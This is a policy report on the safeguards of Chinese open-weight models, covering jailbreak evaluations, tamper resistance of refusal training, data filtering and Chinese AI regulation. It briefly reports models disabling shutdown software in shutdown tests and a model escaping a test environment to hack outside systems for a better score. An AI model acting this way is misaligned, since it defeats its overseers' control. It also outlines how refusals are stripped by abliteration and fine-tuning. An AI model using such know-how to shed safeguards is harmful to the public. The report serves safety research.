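The newer models score well on biology questions. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American developer Reflection compared open-weight models on 200 questions about laboratory work. Kimi K3 got 59.3% right and Qwen3.8-Max 59%, while expert biologists answering questions in their own fields had a median score below 33%. But making a weapon takes much more than answering questions well. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which help from mid-2025 models did not produce a statistically significant improvement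 in novices' overall performance of virology-related laboratory work, although it may have helped with some steps. Nobody has published a similar trial with these Chinese models, so it remains uncertain how dangerous it is when they fail to refuse a question.

CAISI, UK AISI and Concordia AI did not include Qwen3.8 in their evaluations of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The nearest substitute is the result for Qwen3.7 Max, but Alibaba offered that model only as a hosted service, and *BioTIER* counts a block by the provider's filter as a refusal. Someone running Qwen3.8-Max locally, without that filter, might see fewer refusals.

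### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek's August 2026 model is the best available measure of how much protection exists only on the provider's servers. DeepSeek launched the model, V4 Pro 0813, on 13 August and paid for the evaluation, which Concordia published in late November. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes an 84-page report on 36 evaluations: 16 of dangerous abilities, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack. The evaluations covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

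According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the model can help users find and exploit software flaws but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beats human baselines on some biology tests and may help troubleshoot laboratory work. Its dangerous abilities are below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas, and it is substantially safer than the April version of V4 Pro. UK AISI and *BioTIER* tested V4 Pro before August, so their results for it describe older weights.

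Concordia then tried to break the safeguards with adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker changes the prompt in response to the model's answers. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

Suppose a model scores 90 when nobody is attacking it. Jailbreaks lower its score by 50 points, to 40, and the guardrails on the hosted service raise it by 30, to 70. A downloaded copy under the same attack would still score 40, because the service's guardrails don't come with the weights.

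Concordia's published ranges give a rough estimate for the real model, if the losses of 40 to 65 points refer to the model without guardrails. In biology, the gain of 47.3 points would offset at least 70% of the loss. In the area where guardrails helped least, the gain of 18.2 points would offset between 28% and 46%. So in biology the guardrails would provide most of the protection against a determined user, while in at least one other area the service would still be easy to attack even with guardrails.

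The strength of this comparison is that Concordia kept the model and scoring methods the same and changed only whether the guardrails were on. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models changes several things together, because the models differ in their training and only the American ones had filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a new safety index, uses the same approach as CAISI. It runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers and tests closed models through their developers' own services, to copy what a motivated attacker would encounter. This is a sensible way to compare the risks of two releases, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from filters.

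Evidence from other models also suggests that filters produce many of the refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* traced most of the refusals it recorded to filters run by the provider. Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro twice and found that its refusal rate on risky biology prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5% within weeks, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. The API's own filter produced none of the refusals in the first test and almost all of them in the second. Google could make that filter change for every user at once, which DeepSeek cannot do for downloaded copies of V4 Pro.

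Concordia tested the model through an API both with and without guardrails, so if any of the provider's screening stayed on in the runs without guardrails, the real difference is larger. Concordia also attacked the model only with prompts and did not alter its weights, so the score without guardrails is an upper limit on how well a downloaded copy would resist a skilled attacker.

The results also make GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks look less reassuring. CAISI chose from a fixed list of public jailbreaks, which a developer can find and train against, whereas the attacks on V4 Pro adapted to the model. The difference mattered in CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, a different kind of attack. Public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, but an automated search for new ones made progress, and GLM-5.2 resisted it for less time than the closed American models did.

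### How far to trust the evaluators

CAISI is part of a government that competes with China in AI, and a finding of weak Chinese safeguards suits that government. Zhipu cannot rerun CAISI's safeguard tests because CAISI keeps the questions private. CAISI also compared GLM-5.2's refusals with those of four closed American models and no American open-weight ones. *BioTIER* shows that including GPT-oss-120B would have made the contrast smaller, and GLM-5.2 would have compared well with Llama.

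Still, CAISI published several results that favour Zhipu, reporting that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, resisted public jailbreaks and withstood hijacking better than other open-weight models. UK AISI, which works for a different government, also found that safeguards did little to slow exploit work. SecureBio, the American biosecurity organisation behind *BioTIER*, used its own questions and ranked models similarly in biology. The main findings therefore don't depend on trusting CAISI, although the qualification about filters still applies to its comparison with American models.

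Concordia has the opposite conflict of interest, since DeepSeek was its customer. The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review, change or block the findings. A consultancy that hopes for more commissions might still soften its conclusions, but Concordia reported a loss of up to 65 points under attack, which is unfavourable to DeepSeek. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier found V4 Pro's safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

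Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation, provides another check. It tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 without funding or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in 39% of tests in which the model had received a warning, it disabled software meant to shut it down. Concordia's figure for V4 Pro without guardrails was 40%. The models and test conditions differed, and these were tests of human oversight, not misuse, but the results give no sign that Concordia, the paid evaluator, was more lenient. Fangcun also has customers among developers, and Stan reports that it helped Tencent test a model before release.

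One of Concordia's more favourable findings was that V4 Pro with guardrails was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. That is a fair comparison of models only if the others had guardrails too. The evaluation also appeared more than three months after V4 Pro's launch, too late to affect the decision to release it.

### Political controls and misuse safeguards compared

If preparing models to pass China's content-security tests also protected against misuse, the models with the strongest political controls should be among those that most often refuse to help with cyberattacks and weapons. The table compares political controls with these refusals. The political results come from CAISI (DeepSeek's 2025 models), CTGT (V4 Flash), Liu and colleagues (Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max), and Pan and Xu (ChatGLM).

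| Developer | Political controls | Refusal to help with misuse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2025 | R1-0528: the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by November 2025. V3.1: 12% CCP alignment in Chinese | R1-0528: answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak. V3.1: refused 5.6% of risky biology prompts |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | V4 Flash: refused or whitewashed sensitive subjects | V4 Pro (April): occasional cyber refusals; refused under 30% of risky biology prompts |
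| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: one of four Chinese models that refused 86% of requests for political help set in China | K2.6: refused under 30% of risky biology prompts. K3: safeguards did not stop exploit development |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 Max: one of the same four models | Qwen3.7 Max: refused 30 to 50% of risky biology prompts |
| Zhipu | ChatGLM (2023): refused 10% of political questions in Chinese, the fewest of four Chinese models | GLM-5.2: refused most malicious cyber requests, no exploit tasks and 33% of risky biology prompts |

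Political controls and resistance to misuse do not appear to go together. R1-0528, V3.1 and Kimi K2.6 are the only models in the table with results for both, and all three combine political controls with weak resistance to misuse. Zhipu's model had the fewest political refusals among the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's test, and Zhipu now has some of the better misuse results, but the two sets of results are for models about three years apart. Among closed American models, Anthropic's best refuse about 95% of risky biology prompts, although Anthropic has never had to pass a Chinese content-security test.

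The sample is small, with four companies and several pairs of different models, and the tests score different things. The 86% for Kimi and Qwen is a group average, so each model's own rate may be higher or lower. A weak link between political controls and misuse safeguards could easily go unnoticed. The table does show that political controls are not enough to produce misuse safeguards, since DeepSeek's 2025 models had the controls but almost none of the safeguards.

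Alibaba's models could be used to test for a weaker link between political censorship and refusal of misuse requests. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the company Interpretic AI measured political censorship in Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller Qwen model, and published a version with the censorship removed. If that version still refused misuse requests as often as the original, the two kinds of refusal would be largely separate inside the model. If it refused less often, they would probably share some mechanisms, though the editing could also have damaged the model more generally.

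A model could refuse political requests but not misuse requests simply because it learns to refuse what its training examples cover. In Naseh and colleagues' experiment with R1's replies about Taiwan, the evasiveness spread to other subjects, but only closely related ones. Exploits and pathogens are much less related to Taiwan, so a developer would have to add examples about them to make the model refuse those requests.

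Reflection's work on Beam, its first open-weight model, gives some idea of how much training safeguards require. Reflection trained a separate version of the model for safety and then passed its behaviour on to Beam. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of that version's fine-tuning data, and safety tasks had a 5% weight in the reinforcement learning that followed. In Reflection's own evaluation, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

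The more serious drawback was that the model became less useful. During reinforcement learning, the safety version's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Later training reversed much of both changes. A Chinese developer that added such safety training would have to accept that its model would refuse some legitimate questions from programmers and biologists, and the developer would gain nothing on the content-security tests.

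## Whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

None of the tests of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro measured how well the models' safeguards survive changes to the weights. That survival depends mostly on how the developer trained the model. A model that was trained on dangerous material and then trained to refuse questions about it can be made to answer them much more easily than a model that was never trained on the material.

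### Why refusal training is shallow

A model writes its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. Once an answer begins with "I cannot", a refusal is by far the most likely continuation, so even a model with no safety training will appear safe if its answer starts that way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training relies on this effect. The study used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to measure how far safety training had shifted the probabilities of each successive token in Llama and Gemma models. The shift was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

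When a model refuses a question, its weights still contain the knowledge needed for a full answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews research on which parts of a model produce refusals. Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced refusal to a single pattern of internal activity, which abliteration removes. Du and colleagues (2025) found that safety training changes this pattern but leaves the model's representations of knowledge in place. Huang and colleagues (2026) traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and Kazemi and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards through a single neuron. Because refusals depend on so few components, a user can disable them with little damage to the rest of the model.

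Further training easily removes refusals. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, five of which had added defences. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, because a model that complies with everything but no longer works well is of little use. The most effective attack on each model produced a score above 0.74.

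These models had at most 8 billion weights, but larger ones did no better in preliminary tests, where Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may remove some refusals by accident. The score does not measure whether the answers are correct, and removing refusals does not give a model knowledge of pathogens that it lacked.

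### Training against simulated tampering

The best-known attempt to make refusals harder to remove is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. The developer makes a copy of the model and attacks it with several steps of malicious fine-tuning, then adjusts the original so that a copy attacked in the same way would still behave safely. The developer repeats this many times while also training the model to keep its ordinary abilities. Each adjustment needs a new simulated attack, so the method takes a lot of compute.

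TAR has done poorly in other researchers' tests. Hossain and colleagues found that a published TAR version of Llama-3-8B reduced the worst harmfulness score by only 0.12. Before any tampering, the same model scored about 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45% for the original. Part of the drop came from misformatted answers, but most came from wrong ones. Hossain and colleagues then applied TAR and six other defences to three models, and none of the defences withstood full-strength attacks.

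*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and other institutions, makes this kind of training cheaper. Its method, PATCHER, simulates one long attack, records the total change in the weights as an "attack vector", and reuses that vector for many defensive steps. At each step, the developer minimises this combined error on safe answers:

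α × (error with the attack vector added) + (1 − α) × (error without it)

The first term trains the model to stay safe after an attack, the second keeps it safe before one, and α sets the balance between them. The researchers prove that a short simulated attack gives a less accurate training signal as the real attack gets longer, but that reusing the vector for a limited time adds only a small error.

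PATCHER's best result was on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, where 18% of harmful requests succeeded after tampering, compared with 56% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 91% for TAR. When the attacker used a different dataset, PATCHER's figure rose to 71%, against 76% for ordinary fine-tuning. The mathematical argument assumes that the simulated and real attacks use the same data, but a developer cannot choose what data an attacker will use.

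### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. One common method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model so that dangerous text produces internal activity resembling a fixed random pattern, while activity on other text stays the same. The model then does badly on questions about the dangerous subject, as if it had never learned it.

Fine-tuning usually brings the knowledge back quickly. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps, and the longer-lasting ones tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

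In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used RMU to suppress a model's medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. When they fine-tuned the model on medical papers, its error on medical text fell steeply almost at once. This suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

### Filtering the training data

The strongest evidence for a lasting safeguard comes from models trained without the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on all the data and others on a version without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

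The researchers filtered the data in two stages. A keyword search first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, and a small classifier then selected which of those to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

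O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted relearning the filtered knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the post-training defences in the same study. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a form of unlearning. They left TAR out of the comparison because it was expensive and delicate.

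Ten thousand steps is still a modest amount of work. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in rented computing time if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text would be harder to get. The fairly harmless dataset they used, along with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and experts would have to assemble a dangerous one. Nobody has measured how much this would slow a determined group.

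Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that missing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery, and they found conditions in which the *Deep Ignorance* models lost their advantage. The 10,000-step figure therefore applies only to the attacks O'Brien and colleagues tried, and a better attack might need fewer steps.

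### Stronger forms of filtering

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a web page about farming contains one sentence about a disease, their method deletes that sentence and keeps the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. Restoring medical ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document removal as after RMU. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering.

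In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the tokens in a web dataset, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to match one trained on the full dataset.

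| Model size (weights) | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | Filtering documents with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

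For the largest model, suppression raised the required fine-tuning to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the amount needed with document filtering alone. That is still only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used to train the model. The figures are much lower than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably partly because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues asked it specialist questions. On medical questions, suppression had lost its advantage over token filtering by the end of the longest attacks.

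Filtering has proved less durable in specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at several tasks involving viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, but fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance. Fine-tuning the largest model cost at most about $80.

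### Whether the results apply to flagship models

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and the evidence on filtering in larger models is mixed. Filtering reduced the targeted ability more in larger models, in both medicine and protein research. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover the ability, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for one of their tasks. Rathi and Radford also warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

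In the closest test on a large, widely used model, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tried a form of data filtering on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and Casper and colleagues report that it did not work. Casper and colleagues could not tell how much the details of the filter mattered, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed. They also know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer published results from adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could therefore adopt a promising method, but they would have to find out for themselves whether it works on their largest models.

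### What content-security work could contribute

Developers that prepare for China's content-security tests already have many of the tools for filtering. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that the techniques for making models safe work equally well for censorship, since whoever uses them chooses the target. A company that has learned to censor should also be able to use the same techniques against misuse.

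Chinese developers already screen training data with keywords, classifiers and human reviewers. This process is similar to the two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*, so screening for another subject should require little new software or computing power. Not every developer outside China filters for particular dangers. Reflection's filters for Beam covered duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

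Alibaba could use its Qwen3Guard classifier, which already covers weapons instructions and hacking, to find suspicious training documents. But Alibaba built the classifier for conversations, and a research paper looks very different from a chatbot request.

Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the CAC has developers prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. Both figures are well above the minimums in the national standard. About half of the refusal prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The staff who write, grade and update these questions could manage a bank of misuse questions in the same way, with specialists supplying the content.

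Experience with political phrasing may teach a developer little about removing a scientific skill from a model. To pass the tests, a developer has to teach its model to discuss Chinese politics in approved terms, whereas preventing weapons misuse requires the model to lack certain knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws a similar distinction between complex scientific knowledge and simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

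The tests also give developers no reason to make a safeguard durable. Officials and developers question the model without fine-tuning it first, so a refusal that depends on the first few tokens counts as much as one that would survive tampering. A developer could run the same question bank on a tampered copy, but the standard does not require this.

The rules also assume that the adversary is a user in mainland China typing into a monitored service. But someone who downloads the weights can try as many changes as they like without anyone seeing. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

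### Using a political data screen to remove dangerous virology

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that knows ordinary biology but cannot help anyone make a virus more dangerous. The developer already screens its training data for forbidden political content and decides to use the same system. It can replace the keywords quickly, but filtering by keywords alone will remove too much harmless text. Textbooks, vaccine studies and news reports all mention pathogens, and Rathi and Radford point out that "virus" may refer to virology or to computer security.

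The developer needs expert labellers who can tell a routine vaccine paper from one that would help a weapon maker. Its political reviewers probably cannot do this. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on about 198,000 documents, including some labelled by experts. Using imprecise labels may reduce the cost. In Rathi and Radford's tests, classifiers that judged individual tokens learned well from such labels, while those that judged whole documents did not.

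The developer's political classifier is trained on the wrong subject, so screening out dangerous virology requires a new one. The new classifier also needs a much lower error rate. At the national standard's 98% pass mark for software checks, about 600 billion of the more than 30 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training data could be unclean. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, or about 0.001% of 30 trillion. Dangerous text scattered through a huge dataset probably teaches a model less than the same text concentrated in a small one, but a screen could meet the standard and still leave in far more virology than an attacker would need. Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. The classifier would also have to work in every language in the training data.

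To test whether its filter withstands tampering, the developer has to fine-tune a copy of the finished model on relevant material, such as the documents it filtered out, and measure how quickly the missing ability returns. To interpret the result, it also needs a comparison model trained without the filter, and few companies would pay to train a flagship model twice. They would more likely test the filter on small models and assume that the result holds for the large one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments of this kind as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. A developer may discover only after months of training that its filter failed.

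The filtered model would probably be worse at some legitimate biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, document filtering increased the error on medical questions by 1.27 and on biology questions by 0.44, compared with an unfiltered model. Adding suppression raised these increases to 4.09 and 0.59. Most of the added error was in the targeted subject, but a drug company might still notice the rest. The developer could limit this loss by selling trusted laboratories a hosted version with the missing material put back. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could restore the material without training a new model from scratch.

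Removing whole documents from the training data may also make a model worse at deciding when to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without the removed documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions. The model trained with only individual tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. A developer that reused its document screen unchanged could produce a model that refuses too much.

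### Restoring the knowledge with documents or search

A user can give a filtered model the missing information without changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, but none of the defences in the study worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summaries.

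Filtering still gives some protection, because a user has to find the right document first, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can search for the answer may not need the model. But a model can also help with the search. Human experts find technical information more easily than beginners do, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test of this in large models. The flagship models now work as agents that search and read on the user's behalf, so a test without documents or internet access probably overstates how much protection filtering gives.

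### Cyber skill and ordinary programming

A developer can filter much of virology out of its training data and still sell a good coding assistant, but not if it also filters out programming. Writing an exploit draws on the same knowledge of memory, debugging and program behaviour as fixing the flaw. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit a harmful skill so closely tied to a useful one.

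Alibaba tried to separate the two in Qwen4-Max's training data, but outsiders don't have the weights and so cannot measure how well the result would withstand tampering. They could test Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot reduced that model's ability to write exploits after the main training, the results for unlearning suggest that fine-tuning could restore the skill quickly. If it filtered the training data, the model's general coding ability would still make the skill easier for an attacker to add. Suitable training material is also easier to find than in biology, because software makers routinely publish flaws together with their fixes.

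## What Beijing has signalled about open-weight risk

In September 2026, the committee that writes China's AI standards acknowledged that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that nobody can then repair every copy. No rule in force requires developers to make removal harder. The newest binding measure, a registration duty from October 2026, collects information about who exports AI technology and to whom, but not about safeguards.

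| Document | Date | Binding? | Bearing on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | No | Warns that criminals can build on public models |
| AI clause of the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Yes, but the duties fall on the state | Nothing specific |
| Industry ministry's safety benchmark | July 2026 | No | Jailbreak tests for models |
| Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | July 2026 | No, though it guides officials | Favours "open source and openness", alongside control |
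| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No | Acknowledges that people can remove safeguards |
| Registration before export | October 2026 | Yes | Applies to listed AI technology licensed for use abroad |
| Draft export catalogue | October 2026 | Not yet | Bans some exports; automatic licences for open-source releases |

### Framework 2.0 on open models and weapons

The standards committee, TC260, and China's computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the committee's framework in September 2025. Both bodies come under the CAC, which guided the work, and the acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights.

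The framework describes two such risks. Defects in a base model can spread to every model built on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models" if they start from a public one. The only countermeasure it proposes is better assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. It might help a company that unknowingly builds on a faulty model, but it does little against a criminal who retrains a sound one.

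The passage on weapons contains a more useful proposal, which is that developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons out of training. The stated concern is that extremists could use AI systems that retrieve documents to learn about these weapons. Filtering training data has the best record of surviving fine-tuning, but it does little to solve the retrieval problem, because a filtered model can still use the documents it retrieves.

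Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, already mentioned that malicious actors might gain weapons knowledge, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 therefore kept the subject in its frameworks but dropped the passage on malware and weapons from the national standard for generative AI services.

The frameworks sometimes lead to standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The framework grades risk by a system's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its use, but not by whether anyone can download its weights.

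### Framework 3.0 on removable safeguards

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) comes much closer to addressing tampering. Under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms, it states that outsiders cannot easily audit a closed model's safety rules and that users cannot adjust them. It also states that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that no update can fix every copy. The framework separately warns that attackers may alter a model's weights directly or plant backdoors in them.

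The same passage attributes some unreliable safeguards to inadequate safety training, which means the model has not reliably learned the rules it should follow. This criticism concerns what developers train into the weights, so better filters on a hosted service would not address it.

The framework also covers cyber misuse, which is missing from the national standard's list of 31 risks. It warns that attackers can now carry out complex operations by giving instructions in everyday language, and may build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. One of its examples is a model that escaped a test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve its score.

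Version 3.0 is also guidance, but regulators may still use it. In a CCTV interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that officials can use to judge a company's conduct. The interviewer said it draws red lines for downloading and using open-source models. The CAC can inspect a Chinese company that builds a product on public weights, so the company has reason to respect such limits, but a hacker abroad has no such reason.

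According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needs regular professional tests that check for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components and measure the strength of safety guardrails. A researcher at another of the drafting bodies described a system of company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Neither described testing a model after someone has altered its weights.

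### The Cybersecurity Law, Xi's speech and the ministry's benchmark

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It places no binding duty on developers and does not mention open models. Regulators could still cite it as a legal basis for more detailed rules.

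At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His second point, quoted by Webster, was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and Webster also quotes him ending with a request for better measures against loss of control. Some newspapers reported the call for openness as an endorsement of open-weight models.

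The phrase "open source and openness" (*kaiyuan kaifang*) is broader than it sounds in English. It dates from China's 2017 AI plan, several years before ChatGPT. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that the state news agency used it in March 2026 to describe the architecture of AI chips. In a statement, the chair of a high-level meeting at the same conference called an open-source ecosystem an important path for AI development, but also asked governments to respect companies' own choices on matters such as intellectual property. The speech makes a general ban on open weights unlikely in the near term, but it does not promise any developer that its next model will be exempt from controls.

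The industry ministry's benchmark is a more technical project. On 13 July 2026, a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts to help build it. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the centre said existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight and is meant to curb jailbreaks, which the national standard does not test for.

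The ministry's centre plans a benchmark covering 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard. If the two lists are the same, the benchmark, like the standard, will leave out cyberattacks and weapons. A jailbreak test would still be an improvement, because it would identify models that pass when questions are asked plainly but fail when they are disguised. It would not show how a model behaves after fine-tuning.

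### The October export controls

The most concrete signals have come from the commerce ministry, which treats AI as a technology that China might lose. In July 2026, Chinese authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

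On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Companies may not export banned technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

China bans the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restricts the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it would be dangerous in the hands of non-state groups. The ministry has therefore now given misuse by such groups as a reason for legal controls on AI.

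The draft would also ban exports of large models trained on "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever the model's size. Core and important data are the two most sensitive classes in Chinese data law. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence and core government work.

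Under the draft, the ministry would automatically license open-source releases, so a company could in most cases export as soon as it reported the release. The catalogue would not cover technology that is already public or foreign customers' use of Chinese models through an API or app. The draft thus appears to treat publishing restricted AI technology as an export that needs a licence, but it promises that licence without a substantive review. Because the licensing requirement would already exist, a future government could tighten it without introducing a new one.

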